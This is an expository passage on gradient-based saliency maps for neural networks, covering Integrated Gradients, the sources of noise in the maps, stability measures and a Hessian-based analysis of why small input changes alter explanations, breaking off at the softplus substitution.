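# Noise and instability in gradient explanations, and the readability cost of second-order attribution

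## What first-order gradient explanations compute

A gradient explanation uses a neural network's derivatives to explain one of its outputs. Suppose a trained network labels a photograph "greyhound" and someone wants to know which pixels mattered to that label. The derivative of the output with respect to a pixel measures how fast the output would change if only that pixel changed slightly, and a large derivative marks the pixel as important. Computing this derivative for every pixel gives a grid of scores the size of the photograph, which people usually view as a heat map and call a saliency map. The same idea works for the words of a sentence or the entries in a credit application.

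The method takes little compute because one backward pass through the network yields all the derivatives. Researchers have used it on classifiers since around 2010, and others have complained about the maps for nearly as long. The maps often look like static, and they can change completely between two images that a person cannot tell apart. Whether this is a fault in the map, the network or the reader's expectations depends on what exactly the derivatives measure.

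### The network and its derivatives

A classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers called features (x_1 to x_d), and computes a raw score S_c(x), called a logit, for each class c. The softmax then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The predicted class is the one with the highest logit. The decision boundary is the set of inputs where the two highest logits tie and the predicted class changes.

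The network computes the logit from the input through layers of weighted sums, each followed by a simple nonlinear function. In much of the work on saliency maps, that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. A network made only of weighted sums and ReLUs is piecewise linear, meaning that the input space divides into regions, the logit is a linear function of the input inside each region, and its slope changes abruptly where two regions meet.

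First-order explanations of an input use only the gradient ∇S_c(x), which is the list of the logit's d partial derivatives at x. The input Hessian is the d-by-d matrix of the logit's second derivatives, and it measures curvature. Its entry (i, j) is the rate at which the derivative for feature i changes as feature j changes. The parameter Hessian contains second derivatives with respect to the network's weights, and it matters for explanations in terms of training examples.

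For example, a very small ReLU network can compute f(x1, x2) = max(x1, x2) exactly, because max(x1, x2) = x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2) and x2 = ReLU(x2) − ReLU(−x2). The output is 1.01 at both A = (1.01, 1.00) and B = (1.00, 1.01), but the gradient is (1, 0) at A and (0, 1) at B. If f is the logit of one class and the other class has a constant logit, A and B also get the same prediction.

### The plain gradient map

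*How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions* (Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues, 2009) gives the basic definition. In a two-class problem, the explanation of an input x_0 is the gradient ∇p at x_0, where p(x) is the model's probability for the positive class. The sign of each entry shows whether the probability would rise or fall as that feature increases, and the size shows how strongly.

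"How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions" proposes explanations that can differ from case to case, and its iris experiment shows why this is useful. A nearest-neighbour classifier learned to separate *Iris versicolor* from two other species using four measurements per flower, and the gradients came from a smooth approximation of the classifier. Petal length and width mattered most for both of the other species, but in opposite directions, because *setosa* has smaller petals than *versicolor* and *virginica* has larger ones. A single ranking of features for the whole dataset would have hidden this difference.

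Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought the idea to deep image classifiers. Their reasoning starts from a linear model, where the size of each weight is a fair measure of how much its pixel matters. A deep network is not linear, but close to a given image x_0 a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function:

S_c(x) ≈ w · x + b, where w = ∇S_c(x_0)

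The map then shows the absolute value of w at each pixel. For colour images, they kept the largest absolute value among the derivatives for each pixel's three channels. They also interpreted a high value as marking a pixel that needs the least change to affect the class score the most.

Baehrens and colleagues differentiated a probability, while Simonyan and colleagues differentiated the logit. The choice matters. By the chain rule, the gradient of the softmax probability P_c is

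∇P_c = P_c × (∇S_c − Σ_k P_k ∇S_k)

so a map of the probability mixes in the scores of every other class, and a pixel can light up because it counts against a rival. Simonyan and colleagues gave much the same reason for preferring logits when they synthesised images that maximise a class: the optimiser can raise a probability by pushing the other classes down. Most later work on saliency maps uses logits too.

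There is early evidence that large derivatives carry information about where the object is in an image. Simonyan and colleagues entered the 2013 ImageNet localisation contest with boxes drawn from their saliency maps, after using colour segmentation to fill in the rest of the object. Their error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winning system, which had been trained on human-drawn boxes. It is harder to establish whether the maps mark the pixels that the network relied on.

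Gradient explanations can miss a feature that affects the output, a failure known as the saturation problem. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, considered a one-feature network, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). Its output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat as x increases to 2. The gradient at x = 2 is therefore zero, so a gradient map gives the network's only feature a score of zero.

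### Contributions measured from a baseline

A gradient measures what a small change would do. People often want to know something else, namely how much each feature contributed to the output. In a linear model the natural answer is the weight multiplied by the feature's value, and gradient times input carries that over to networks:

x_i × ∂S_c(x)/∂x_i

At A this gives (1.01, 0) and at B it gives (0, 1.01). In both cases the scores add up to the output, which is not true in general. It holds for max(x1, x2) because doubling both features doubles the output, and any ReLU network without bias terms (constants added to the weighted sums) behaves the same way. Most networks do have bias terms. The saturated example above has them, and its gradient times input at x = 2 is zero, just as its gradient is. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, state that the scores add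 up to the output only when the function is linear, which is slightly too strict, since max(x1, x2) is not linear.

Integrated Gradients is the repair that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed. It needs a baseline x', a reference input that stands for the absence of any signal, such as a black image. The method moves along the straight line from the baseline to the input, averages the gradient on the way, and multiplies by the distance each feature has travelled:

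IG_i(x) = (x_i − x'_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x' + α(x − x'))/∂x_i dα

In the saturated example, the slope is 1 over the first half of the line from baseline 0 to input 2, and 0 over the second half. Multiplying the average slope of one half by the distance of 2 gives the feature a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output.

Integrated gradients satisfies completeness, meaning that the scores always sum to f(x) − f(x'). This follows because, along the line from x' to x, f is a function of α alone, and its derivative is the sum over features of (x_i − x'_i) times the partial derivative. Integrating that derivative from 0 to 1 gives the difference between the endpoints. Programs approximate the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually approximated it to within 5%, though their translation network needed 100 to 1,000, and they advised checking that the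 scores add up to the expected difference.

Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the features. The division depends on the baseline, as Sarpong and Commey show with f = x1 × x2 at the input (1, 1). From the baseline (0, 0), each feature gets one half. From (1, 0), the first feature gets nothing and the second gets everything. Both answers are correct, because they compare the input with different baselines. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out that with a zero baseline, the factor x_i − x'_i is close to zero for every dark pixel in an image, so a dark object can hardly appear on the map however much it mattered to the prediction.

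The split also depends on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues give the case of min(x1, x2) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). Integrated Gradients assigns the whole change to x1, the smaller feature, which determines the output. A rival method from economics, which switches features on one at a time and averages over the possible orders, gives each feature half. They call the preference between the two "somewhat subjective". They also argued that the straight line is the only path that treats interchangeable features alike, but other researchers later found counterexamples to the paper's uniqueness claims. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) recounts this history and proves new results from different sets of axioms. Integrated Gradients is therefore a convention, though a well-supported one. On max(x1, x2) with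 baseline (0, 0), it and gradient times input both give (1.01, 0) at A and (0, 1.01) at B.

An influence function scores training examples instead of input features. It estimates how much the loss, which measures how wrong a prediction is, would have changed on one test input if a given training example had been weighted slightly more or less in training.

### Noise, instability and unfaithfulness

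Critics of these methods tend to conflate three complaints. Each complaint requires different evidence, and an explanation can have one of these problems without the others.

A single saliency map is noisy when it has scattered high scores that correspond to nothing a person can recognise in the input. *Robust Explainability* (Nielsen, Dera and colleagues, 2021) named noise the major challenge with saliency maps. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still describes gradient-based maps as often dominated by noise, and treats it as uncertain whether the noise reflects features that the model has learned or a limitation of the method. To reduce the noise, it uses the standard method introduced by *SmoothGrad* (2017), which averages maps over randomly perturbed copies of the input. Whether a map looks noisy depends partly on the viewer, because a network may well use patterns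 that a person cannot make out.

Instability is judged by comparing the explanations of two inputs. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, require that similar inputs not get substantially different explanations. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, also require that the predicted label stay the same, so a change in the decision can't easily justify the change in explanation. A stricter, mathematical version requires a constant L such that the explanations of any two inputs never differ by more than L times the distance between the inputs. No such constant exists for the gradient of max(x1, x2). Between A and B the gradient changes by 100 times as much as the input does, and moving the two points closer together on either side of the crease raises the ratio without limit. This example contains no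 noise, and both maps are easy to read because each consists of a one and a zero.

Faithfulness is the match between an explanation and what the model computes. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to distinguish it from other desirable properties of an explanation and to treat it as a matter of degree. An unstable explanation can still be faithful. Ghorbani and colleagues, whose work did most to publicise unstable maps, noted that the saliency map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at both inputs, and that the maps differ because the network behaves differently at each. At A, for example, a tiny change to x2 does not change the output.

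*ExSum* (2022) goes further, arguing that the two demands generally conflict. Its example is a decision tree that first splits on one feature. Two inputs that differ only on that feature, with values of 2.99 and 3.01, go down different branches, and the model may use quite different features from there on, so a correct explanation should differ between them. *ExSum* also concedes that erratic behaviour is harder for a person to understand, even when the explanation reports it accurately.

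A clean map can also be unfaithful to the network. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative signals as they pass back through each ReLU, produces clean, sharp maps. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the top down. The plain gradient map changed, but the guided backpropagation map stayed the same even after the network had lost everything it had learned, so it cannot have depended much on that learning.

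Whether a gradient is faithful also depends on the question it is used to answer. In the saturated example, the zero gradient at x = 2 correctly describes the effect of a small change, but it is a bad measure of whether the feature mattered compared with its absence. For a real network, nobody knows the true answer to the second kind of question, so explanations can't be checked against it. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* treats this lack of a ground truth as the central difficulty of the field.

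### Measuring how far two maps differ

Instability is the easiest of the complaints to put a number on, because it only requires comparing two maps. Spearman rank correlation ranks the features by score in each map and correlates the ranks. With n features, no ties, and a difference r_i between the two ranks of feature i, it equals

1 − 6 Σ r_i² / (n(n² − 1))

A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse order. The gradients at A and B have a correlation of −1. The result can depend on whether researchers rank signed or absolute scores. When *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* randomised the top layers of a network, the signed correlation for Integrated Gradients fell to zero almost at once, while the correlation of absolute values stayed high.

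Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-scoring features that two maps have in common. It suits a reader who looks only at the brightest spots. Ghorbani and colleagues used k = 1,000 for ImageNet pixels and k = 5 for influential training images. Two unrelated maps of d features would share k/d of their top k features on average, so an overlap is hard to interpret without comparing it to k/d. The overlap between A and B at k = 1 is zero.

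Structural similarity, or SSIM, comes from image processing and compares two maps a and b patch by patch:

SSIM = (2μ_a μ_b + k1)(2σ_ab + k2) / ((μ_a² + μ_b² + k1)(σ_a² + σ_b² + k2))

Here μ is a patch's mean, σ² its variance, σ_ab the covariance between the two patches, and k1 and k2 are small constants that prevent division by zero. SSIM captures shapes that ranks cannot, but it falls close to zero when two patches are uncorrelated, because their covariance is then zero. This weakness matters for gradient maps. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that uncorrelated random maps have very low SSIM, and concludes that the score cannot separate the effect of changing the model from the amount of noise in the maps. Similarly, a low SSIM between the maps of two nearby inputs may reflect a real change in the explanation or only noise in both maps.

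None of these measures exactly matches the change a viewer sees. Ghorbani and colleagues also measured how far a map's centre of mass moved, and found that this agreed best with the change people saw. In their tests, random pixel changes lowered the rank correlation and the top-1,000 overlap but left the overall shape of the maps largely intact.

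## Where the noise in a single saliency map comes from

Researchers have proposed several causes for the scattered scores in a saliency map, and more than one can operate at once. Some lie in the network's architecture, some in its training, and one in the choice of output to differentiate. The evidence is uneven. Researchers have tested the explanation for pooling layers by replacing the suspected part, and the noise fell. Some of the other explanations rest on a theorem about untrained networks or an argument about what could happen.

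### Shattered gradients

In a ReLU network, the derivative of the output with respect to one input feature is a sum over paths from that feature to the output. Each path passes through one neuron per layer and contributes the product of the weights along it, but only if every neuron on the path is active. A neuron is active when its ReLU receives a positive number. A different input can activate different neurons, which changes the sum.

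Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, worked out how different the two sums are. They considered a network with random initial weights and a typical pair of inputs, for which half the neurons in each layer are active for each input and a quarter are active for both. A path that is active for one input then has a one-in-two chance, at each layer, of staying active for the other. Weights along different paths are uncorrelated, so only the shared paths make the gradients alike, and across L layers their correlation is

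1/2^L

After ten layers this is about 0.001. To show the effect, they built networks with one input, one output and 200 neurons in each hidden layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the gradient drifts like a random walk, because moving the input past a neuron's threshold adds or removes only one term. With 24 layers, it looks like white noise, in which neighbouring values are uncorrelated.

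Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, give the gradient a route that does not depend on which neurons are active. With skip connections alone, the correlation falls more slowly, as (3/4)^L in a network of L layers. Most networks with skip connections also use batch normalisation, which rescales the values in the network to a standard mean and spread. With batch normalisation and a factor β that scales what each layer adds, the correlation falls only as 1/(β√L). For a 100-layer network, Balduzzi and colleagues calculated a correlation of 0.7 with β = 0.1 and 0.1 with β = 1. They also found that in convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, gradients came to resemble white noise much faster with depth if the network had no skip connections.

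It is unclear how much this shattering affects the saliency map of a trained classifier. The theorem describes networks at initialisation, and its authors expected shattering to decrease during training. It also compares gradients at different inputs, whereas a noisy map shows the gradient at one input. But when the gradient fluctuates quickly between nearby inputs, its value at any one of them poorly represents the surrounding region, and each pixel's score includes its own fluctuation.

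### Pooling and striding

Convolutional networks shrink the image as it passes through them. A max-pooling layer does this by replacing each small block of values with the largest one, and a strided layer does it by applying its operation only at, say, every second position. On the backward pass, max pooling sends the whole derivative to the position that held the largest value and zero to the rest of the block. This leaves a fine checkerboard pattern in the gradient, which the remaining layers pass back to the pixels. Average pooling instead spreads the derivative evenly over the block.

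In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) measured the pattern with a Fourier transform, which separates an image into coarse components (low frequencies) and fine ones (high frequencies). They averaged the spectra of maps for 1,000 images, averaged again over all directions, and fitted a straight line to the resulting curve. A slope near zero means that fine detail is almost as strong as coarse structure. Gradient-based maps had more high-frequency power than maps from methods that alter the image and record how the output changes.

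They then followed the gradient back through two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG16. High-frequency power jumped at each point where the network shrinks the image. An untrained ResNet50 had much the same profile as a trained one, so learning cannot be the main cause. Switching to average pooling lowered the high-frequency power, but some remained, perhaps because of striding. In VGG16, pooling at every position instead of every second one also lowered it, but going from every second position to every fourth made little difference.

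Muzellec and colleagues' remedy, FORGrad, removes everything above a cut-off frequency from the gradient before the method builds its map. They chose the cut-off separately for each network and method, picking the one with the highest faithfulness score on 1,280 ImageNet images, and reported results on 1,280 others. To compute the score, they add pixels to a blank image in order of importance, which should raise the predicted probability quickly, and delete them from the full image in the same order, which should lower it quickly. The score is the insertion result minus the deletion result, so higher is better.

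| Map | ResNet50, before → after | ConvNeXt, before → after | Vision transformer, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.18 → 0.28 | −0.01 → 0.06 | 0.09 → 0.10 |
| Gradient times input | 0.20 → 0.26 | 0.05 → 0.06 | 0.16 → 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.24 → 0.31 | 0.11 → 0.07 | 0.19 → 0.21 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.23 → 0.37 | 0.02 → 0.05 | 0.11 → 0.17 |

On ResNet50, filtered SmoothGrad scored close to RISE, which masks random parts of the image and had the best score of any method, 0.41. RISE took 626 seconds for 100 images, and filtered SmoothGrad took 48. The gains from filtering were smaller on ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, where Integrated Gradients got worse. Filtering barely changed results on a second measure, which correlates the scores of random groups of pixels with the effect of removing them. Muzellec and colleagues attribute this to the measure, and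 they have some evidence, since random fine-grained maps scored 0.31 on it and random smooth blobs scored 0.14.

They also checked whether the network is sensitive to the detail that the filter removes, by using the gradient to predict how the output changes when the image changes slightly. The filtered gradient did almost as well as the original and much better than a zero or shuffled one, so they concluded that the high frequencies are uninformative. However, how demanding this test is depends on the image changes it uses. Filtering doesn't affect the prediction for a smooth change, but it would clearly affect the prediction for a change that followed the checkerboard.

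### Irrelevant features that pass through ReLU

Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) complained in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* that researchers kept building denoising methods on explanations of the noise that nobody had properly tested. Their own explanation is that a ReLU blocks the derivative only when its neuron is inactive, so background pixels get a non-zero score if neurons that respond to irrelevant background stay active. The backward pass also multiplies layer by layer, so small values high in the network can grow on the way down. They saw faint background values build up this way in Inception v4, an ImageNet classifier.

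To test whether a saliency map can highlight useless pixels, researchers replaced the top-left 10 × 10 pixels of every CIFAR-10 training image with random values and trained a network on the altered images. Accuracy hardly changed, but the saliency maps still had non-zero scores in that corner.

Kim and colleagues also examined activations inside a network. For 100 correctly classified images, they separated the object from the background, blanked out activations in one region or the other in random order, and tracked the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit. Blanking out the object reduced the gap more than blanking out the background, yet the network seemed to keep background activations about as readily as object activations. The explanation depends on this second observation, which is the weakest part of the evidence because they judged it by eye and left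 measuring it to later work.

Their remedy, RectGrad, lets the derivative through a neuron only if the neuron's activation times its gradient exceeds a threshold. In most of their comparisons, the threshold kept roughly the top 2% of these products. The maps are much cleaner, with little highlighted in the background. But discarding small contributions at every layer would produce clean maps whatever had caused the noise, so the clean maps do little to confirm the explanation. RectGrad also introduces a distortion, which *Input Bias in Rectified Gradients and Modified Saliency Maps* (2020) traced to the last step, where the scores are multiplied by the pixel values. Image classifiers usually centre those values on zero, so pixels of roughly average colour get low scores however much they matter to the classification. The proposed fix is to drop the multiplication.

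### Differences between training runs

Training starts from random weights and feeds in the data in random order, so two runs of the same recipe produce two different networks. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, measured how much this matters for the maps. They trained 30 copies of each of three convolutional architectures and compared the copies' maps for the same image, using the signal-to-noise ratio

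SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

where μ is the average map over the copies, σ is the standard deviation at each pixel, and the bars denote the length of the vector. For plain gradients the ratio lay between 0.44 and 0.59 on CIFAR-10 and Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. In other words, the variation between runs was around twice as large as what the runs had in common. The 30 copies of ResNet18 trained on Imagenette had nearly the same accuracy, from 87.4% to 89.1%, and yet for one picture of a golf ball two of the copies highlighted almost entirely different areas.

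Random starting weights account for only part of the variation. Giving every copy the same starting weights raised the ratio from 0.69 to 0.83, so much of the variation comes from the random order of the data. In smaller networks trained on pictures of clothing, wider layers raised the ratio and extra layers lowered it. Adding ReLUs or max-pooling lowered it sharply. The sharp corner of the ReLU does not seem to be the cause, however, since a VGG19 network with a smooth activation function gave much the same results.

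Averaging the maps of n networks reduces the variation by a factor of √n, so using 50 networks reduces it about sevenfold but takes 50 times as much training. Without such averaging, Grad-CAM was the only method to reach a ratio above 1. When applied to the top of the network, it did so in five of the six combinations of architecture and dataset. In that form, Grad-CAM builds its heat map from a late layer, so the map is coarse and can look blocky. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) shows square blocks in the Grad-CAM maps of networks whose last layer is a 7 × 7 grid. The blocks appear because the method stretches each cell over 32 × 32 pixels.

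Variation between runs is a serious problem for someone who studies a network to learn about the world, such as which features of a tissue sample predict how a tumour will respond to treatment. It matters less to someone who wants to explain one network, because two networks may rely on different pixels and each map may be right about its own network. Woerl and colleagues thought that some of the variation came from networks relying on different features of the class and some was background noise, but the signal-to-noise ratio cannot separate the two.

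### A term common to every logit

Part of a saliency map may have no connection with the prediction at all. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, start from the fact that a classifier's probabilities do not fix its logits. Take any function g of the input and add it to every logit. Each exponential in the softmax then gains the same factor, exp(g), which cancels between the top and bottom of the fraction. The probabilities, the predictions and the training loss all stay the same. The logit gradient does not:

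∇(S_c + g) = ∇S_c + ∇g

Since g can be anything, the map can be anything too. Suppose a two-class network has the logit max(x1, x2) for one class and 0 for the other. At A = (1.01, 1.00), the gradient of the first logit is (1, 0). Adding 5x2 to both logits changes this gradient to (1, 5), so x2 now looks five times as important as x1, although the classifier gives every input the same probabilities as before. *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) makes the same kind of change to a real VGG19 network. The change badly distorted the heat maps computed from logits but did not affect those computed from probabilities.

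This proves that a logit map can contain an irrelevant component, but not that ordinary training produces a large one. Adding g leaves the usual classification loss unchanged, so the loss does not penalize it. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) therefore raises the possibility that two training runs could produce the same probabilities but very different logit gradients.

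Srinivas and Fleuret asked instead why logit gradients show as much structure as they do. They suggested that the logits also act as a rough model of what images of each class look like. If exp(S_c(x)) is proportional to the density of images x in class c, the logit gradient is the gradient of the log density, and it will look orderly to the extent that this model fits real images. They tested this on CIFAR-100 by training networks to fit the density better or worse, then replacing the lowest-scoring pixels of each image with the image's mean value and measuring how well accuracy held up. Accuracy held up best in the networks with the better fit and worst in the one with the worse fit.

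Srinivas and Fleuret found that maps from the better-fitting networks more accurately showed which pixels the ordinary network could do without than the ordinary network's own maps did. This result weakens the case for trusting a plain gradient map, and they advised practitioners to avoid logit gradients if they can.

A term common to all the logits does not affect the gradient of a probability or the gradient of the difference between two logits. But the gradient of a probability shrinks towards zero as the probability approaches zero or one, so a confident prediction leaves little to display. Gradients of the loss have a similar weakness, and tiny ripples in the loss can also disturb them. Adding ε sin(mx) to a loss changes its value by at most ε but can change its slope by as much as mε, which is large when m is large enough.

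### Whether the noise is real signal

*SmoothGrad* had suggested that the noise may accurately reflect what the network does, and that the scattered pixels are central to how it decides. This view has considerable support. The gradient is an exact derivative, so a pixel with a high score really does affect the logit when it changes slightly. Even the checkerboard from max-pooling is correct in this sense, because a tiny change to a value that is not the largest in its block does not affect the output. Plain gradients also pass the weight-randomisation test that the much cleaner guided backpropagation maps fail. Kim and colleagues cite several studies in which ordinary classifiers learn features only weakly correlated with the class, and such features could easily look like scattered dots to a person. They concede that their random-patch experiment does not make all of the noise irrelevant.

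People usually read the bright pixels in a saliency map as the ones the decision depended on. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021) tested this reading in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* For every image, they kept the pixels with the largest gradients, set the rest to zero, trained a new network on the masked images and measured its accuracy. They then did the same with the pixels with the smallest gradients and subtracted the second accuracy from the first. If large gradients mark the informative pixels, the difference should be positive.

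It was positive for a simple fully connected network on photographs of house numbers. But across their four image datasets, they concluded that the gradients of ordinarily trained networks can grossly violate the assumption. Adversarially trained networks, which learn from deliberately perturbed images, satisfied it reasonably well. In a related experiment on CIFAR-10, Kim and colleagues had removed the highest-scoring pixels and retrained the network. Accuracy after retraining, averaged over the amount removed, was 0.557 for plain gradients and 0.556 for a random ordering. A good map should leave less accuracy than a random one, so plain gradients were no better than random at choosing which pixels to remove.

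Retraining shows whether pixels carry enough information for a new network, but the original network may use only part of that information. Shah and colleagues therefore also built a dataset, BlockMNIST, in which the informative pixels are known in advance. Each image has two blocks, one above the other in random order. One block holds a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other holds a fixed pattern that doesn't help identify the class. Ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks. Shah and colleagues proposed that this happens through feature leakage, in which a map highlights the places where the digit appears in other images as well as its place in this one. They proved that leakage occurs in a simplified version of the task for very wide networks with one hidden layer.

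The BlockMNIST result is partly compatible with the truthful reading. A network that must recognise a digit in either position has to be sensitive to both, and the gradient correctly reflects that sensitivity. It is a mistake, however, to read the bright patch on the empty block as part of the reason for this particular prediction. A reader could make the same mistake with the random corner in the CIFAR-10 experiment.

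Tests on the network itself are better at separating the two readings. The untrained ResNet50 already has the high-frequency pattern, so learned features cannot explain the noise present at that stage. If the decision depended on the scattered pixels, blanking out the background should hurt the prediction as much as blanking out the object, but in the feature-map experiment it did not. Filtering out the fine detail should also make a map worse at picking the pixels that raise or lower the predicted probability. On ResNet50 it made the plain gradient considerably better at this, although the researchers had tuned the filter for that score. The softmax argument provides a further test, which is to map the difference between two logits. Any noise that disappears in that map cannot have affected the choice between those two classes.

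For convolutional networks, the evidence favours the view that much of the fine-grained noise is an artefact, in the sense that it is a poor guide to what the prediction depended on. The noise still reflects the gradient correctly, and some of the scattered pixels may turn out to matter.

### Transformers

Most of this evidence comes from convolutional networks, and not all of it carries over to transformers. A vision transformer, which splits the image into square patches and processes them together as lists of numbers, has no max-pooling. Muzellec and colleagues found that its gradients were smoother even before filtering, which fits the small gains from filtering. They suspected that transformers involve a different mechanism.

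The patches also leave a pattern in the maps. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* compares a vision transformer with two ResNets, using maps that show which pixels of a test image link it to a given training image. The transformer's maps had a visible grid of 16 × 16-pixel squares, because the derivative reaches the pixels separately through each patch. *Does Explainability Transfer?* reports that gradient maps of Swin, a transformer that processes the image in local windows, have a fine texture that lines up with the windows. The paper noted this texture but did not measure it.

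The effect of depth is less settled than the theory of shattered gradients might suggest. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, the deeper ResNet-50 gave slightly less noisy maps than ResNet-18, but Woerl and colleagues found more variation between runs in ResNet-101 than in ResNet-18. Both results may be right, since they concern different kinds of map and noise.

Recent work on "artifacts" in vision transformers mostly concerns attention maps, which show how strongly the network weights each patch when it combines information. An earlier proposal was to remove these artifacts by adding empty input tokens called registers. Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues (2026), in *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?*, confirmed several of the claims behind this proposal but found that some do not hold for every model. *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) argues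 that the abnormally large token values that registers suppress are not the root cause of the artifacts. Neither result explains noise in a gradient map.

The softmax argument applies unchanged to transformers and to language models, which use a softmax to turn one logit per vocabulary item into probabilities for the next token. Adding the same function of the text to every logit would not change the probabilities but could change which words a logit gradient highlights.

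## Why a small change in the input can change the whole map

Two nearly identical inputs get different saliency maps when the gradient of the logit differs between them. The input Hessian determines how quickly the gradient changes in a smooth network, while in a ReLU network the gradient changes in jumps.

### The Hessian times the perturbation

Add a small perturbation δ to an input x. Each entry of the gradient is itself a function of the input, so it has a first-order Taylor expansion of its own. The entry for feature i changes by about

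H_i1 δ_1 + H_i2 δ_2 + … + H_id δ_d

where H_ij is the entry of the input Hessian for features i and j. For all the features together, this becomes

∇S(x + δ) − ∇S(x) ≈ Hδ

Ghorbani and colleagues based their explanation of unstable maps on this relation. For example, the function f = x1 × x2 has gradient (x2, x1). Its Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it, so a change in x1 alters only the score of x2. Moving from (1, 1) to (1.1, 1) changes the gradient from (1, 1) to (1, 1.1). Changing one pixel in an image can likewise alter the scores of pixels elsewhere.

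A small perturbation δ can change the gradient map while the output S stays the same to first order. The first-order change in S is ∇S · δ, which is zero when δ is at right angles to the gradient. With d features there are d − 1 independent directions of this kind, and the gradient may change quickly along any of them.

The Hessian's eigenvalues determine how much a small perturbation can change the gradient in the worst case. An eigenvector is a direction that the matrix only scales or flips, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Wang et al., 2020) shows that, to first order, a perturbation of length r can change the gradient by at most r times the largest absolute eigenvalue. The paper also states a bound that depends only on how fast the output can change, but this cannot hold in general, because limiting the slope does not limit the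 curvature. For example, the output of max(x1, x2) never changes by more than the input does, but its gradient still jumps.

### A network with one layer

In a linear model, S = w · x, the gradient is w at every input. The Hessian is zero and no perturbation can change the map. The simplest model that can have an unstable gradient puts a nonlinear function g after the weighted sum, S = g(w · x). The chain rule gives

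∇S = g'(w · x) w

Hδ = g''(w · x) (w · δ) w

Dividing the change in a feature's score by the score itself gives the relative change, which is the same for every feature:

(w · δ) × g''(w · x) / g'(w · x)

If no feature may change by more than ε, the worst perturbation raises every feature with a positive weight and lowers every feature with a negative weight, each by ε. Every term of w · δ is then positive, and the total is ε(|w_1| + … + |w_d|). Ghorbani and colleagues take the Euclidean length of w as fixed, because training usually penalises large weights. If that length is 1 and the weights are all the same size, each has absolute value 1/√d, and the absolute values add up to √d. The worst relative change therefore grows with the square root of the number of features. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 features, and the square root of that is about 388.

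Random changes of the same size have much less effect, because most of the terms cancel. If each feature goes up or down by ε at random, w · δ is typically about ε, however many features there are. On such an image, a chosen perturbation therefore makes w · δ around 388 times as large as a random one does.

The gap is not always this wide. For a Hessian with eigenvalues λ_1 to λ_d, random changes of ±ε typically alter the gradient by

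ε √(λ_1² + … + λ_d²)

whereas the worst perturbation of the same Euclidean length alters it by ε√d times the largest |λ|. The ratio between the two is √d if a single eigenvalue dominates, as in the one-layer model, and 1 if all the eigenvalues have the same size. So a map can be fairly steady under random noise and still be easy to change deliberately.

The one-layer model does not fully explain unstable maps, because it changes every score by the same factor and so never changes the ranking of the features. Ghorbani and colleagues also rescale every map so that its scores add up to 1, which removes the factor altogether. The pattern can change only if there are several hidden neurons. The gradient is then a sum of the neurons' weight vectors, each multiplied by its own slope, and a perturbation can raise some slopes while lowering others. The argument about dimension still applies to each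 neuron's input.

Ghorbani and colleagues found that maps for CIFAR-10 images, which have only 3,072 features, were harder to change than maps for ImageNet images. This agrees with the argument, but the two experiments also used different networks.

In the one-layer model, the perturbation that changes the gradient most also changes the output most, so it would be hard to alter the map without affecting the prediction. This is not true of deeper networks. For 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between the direction that most changes the map and the direction that most changes the prediction score, and concluded that the two can be perpendicular.

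### Jumps at the kinks of a ReLU network

The Hessian of a ReLU network is zero everywhere except at the kinks, where a neuron switches on or off. By the relation above, a perturbation therefore does not change the gradient, which holds only while the input stays within one linear region. When the input crosses a kink, the gradient gains or loses the whole contribution of the neuron that switched.

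In the network for max(x1, x2), the neuron ReLU(x1 − x2) has a kink where x1 = x2. At A = (1.01, 1.00) the neuron is active and contributes (1, −1) to the gradient. The x2 term contributes (0, 1), so the total is (1, 0). At B = (1.00, 1.01) the neuron is inactive, so the gradient is just (0, 1). The Hessian is zero at both points, so it doesn't indicate that the gradient jumps between them.

To bring the Hessian back into the analysis, researchers replace the ReLU with a smooth function called softplus:

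softplus_β(z) = (1/β) log(1 + e^(βz))

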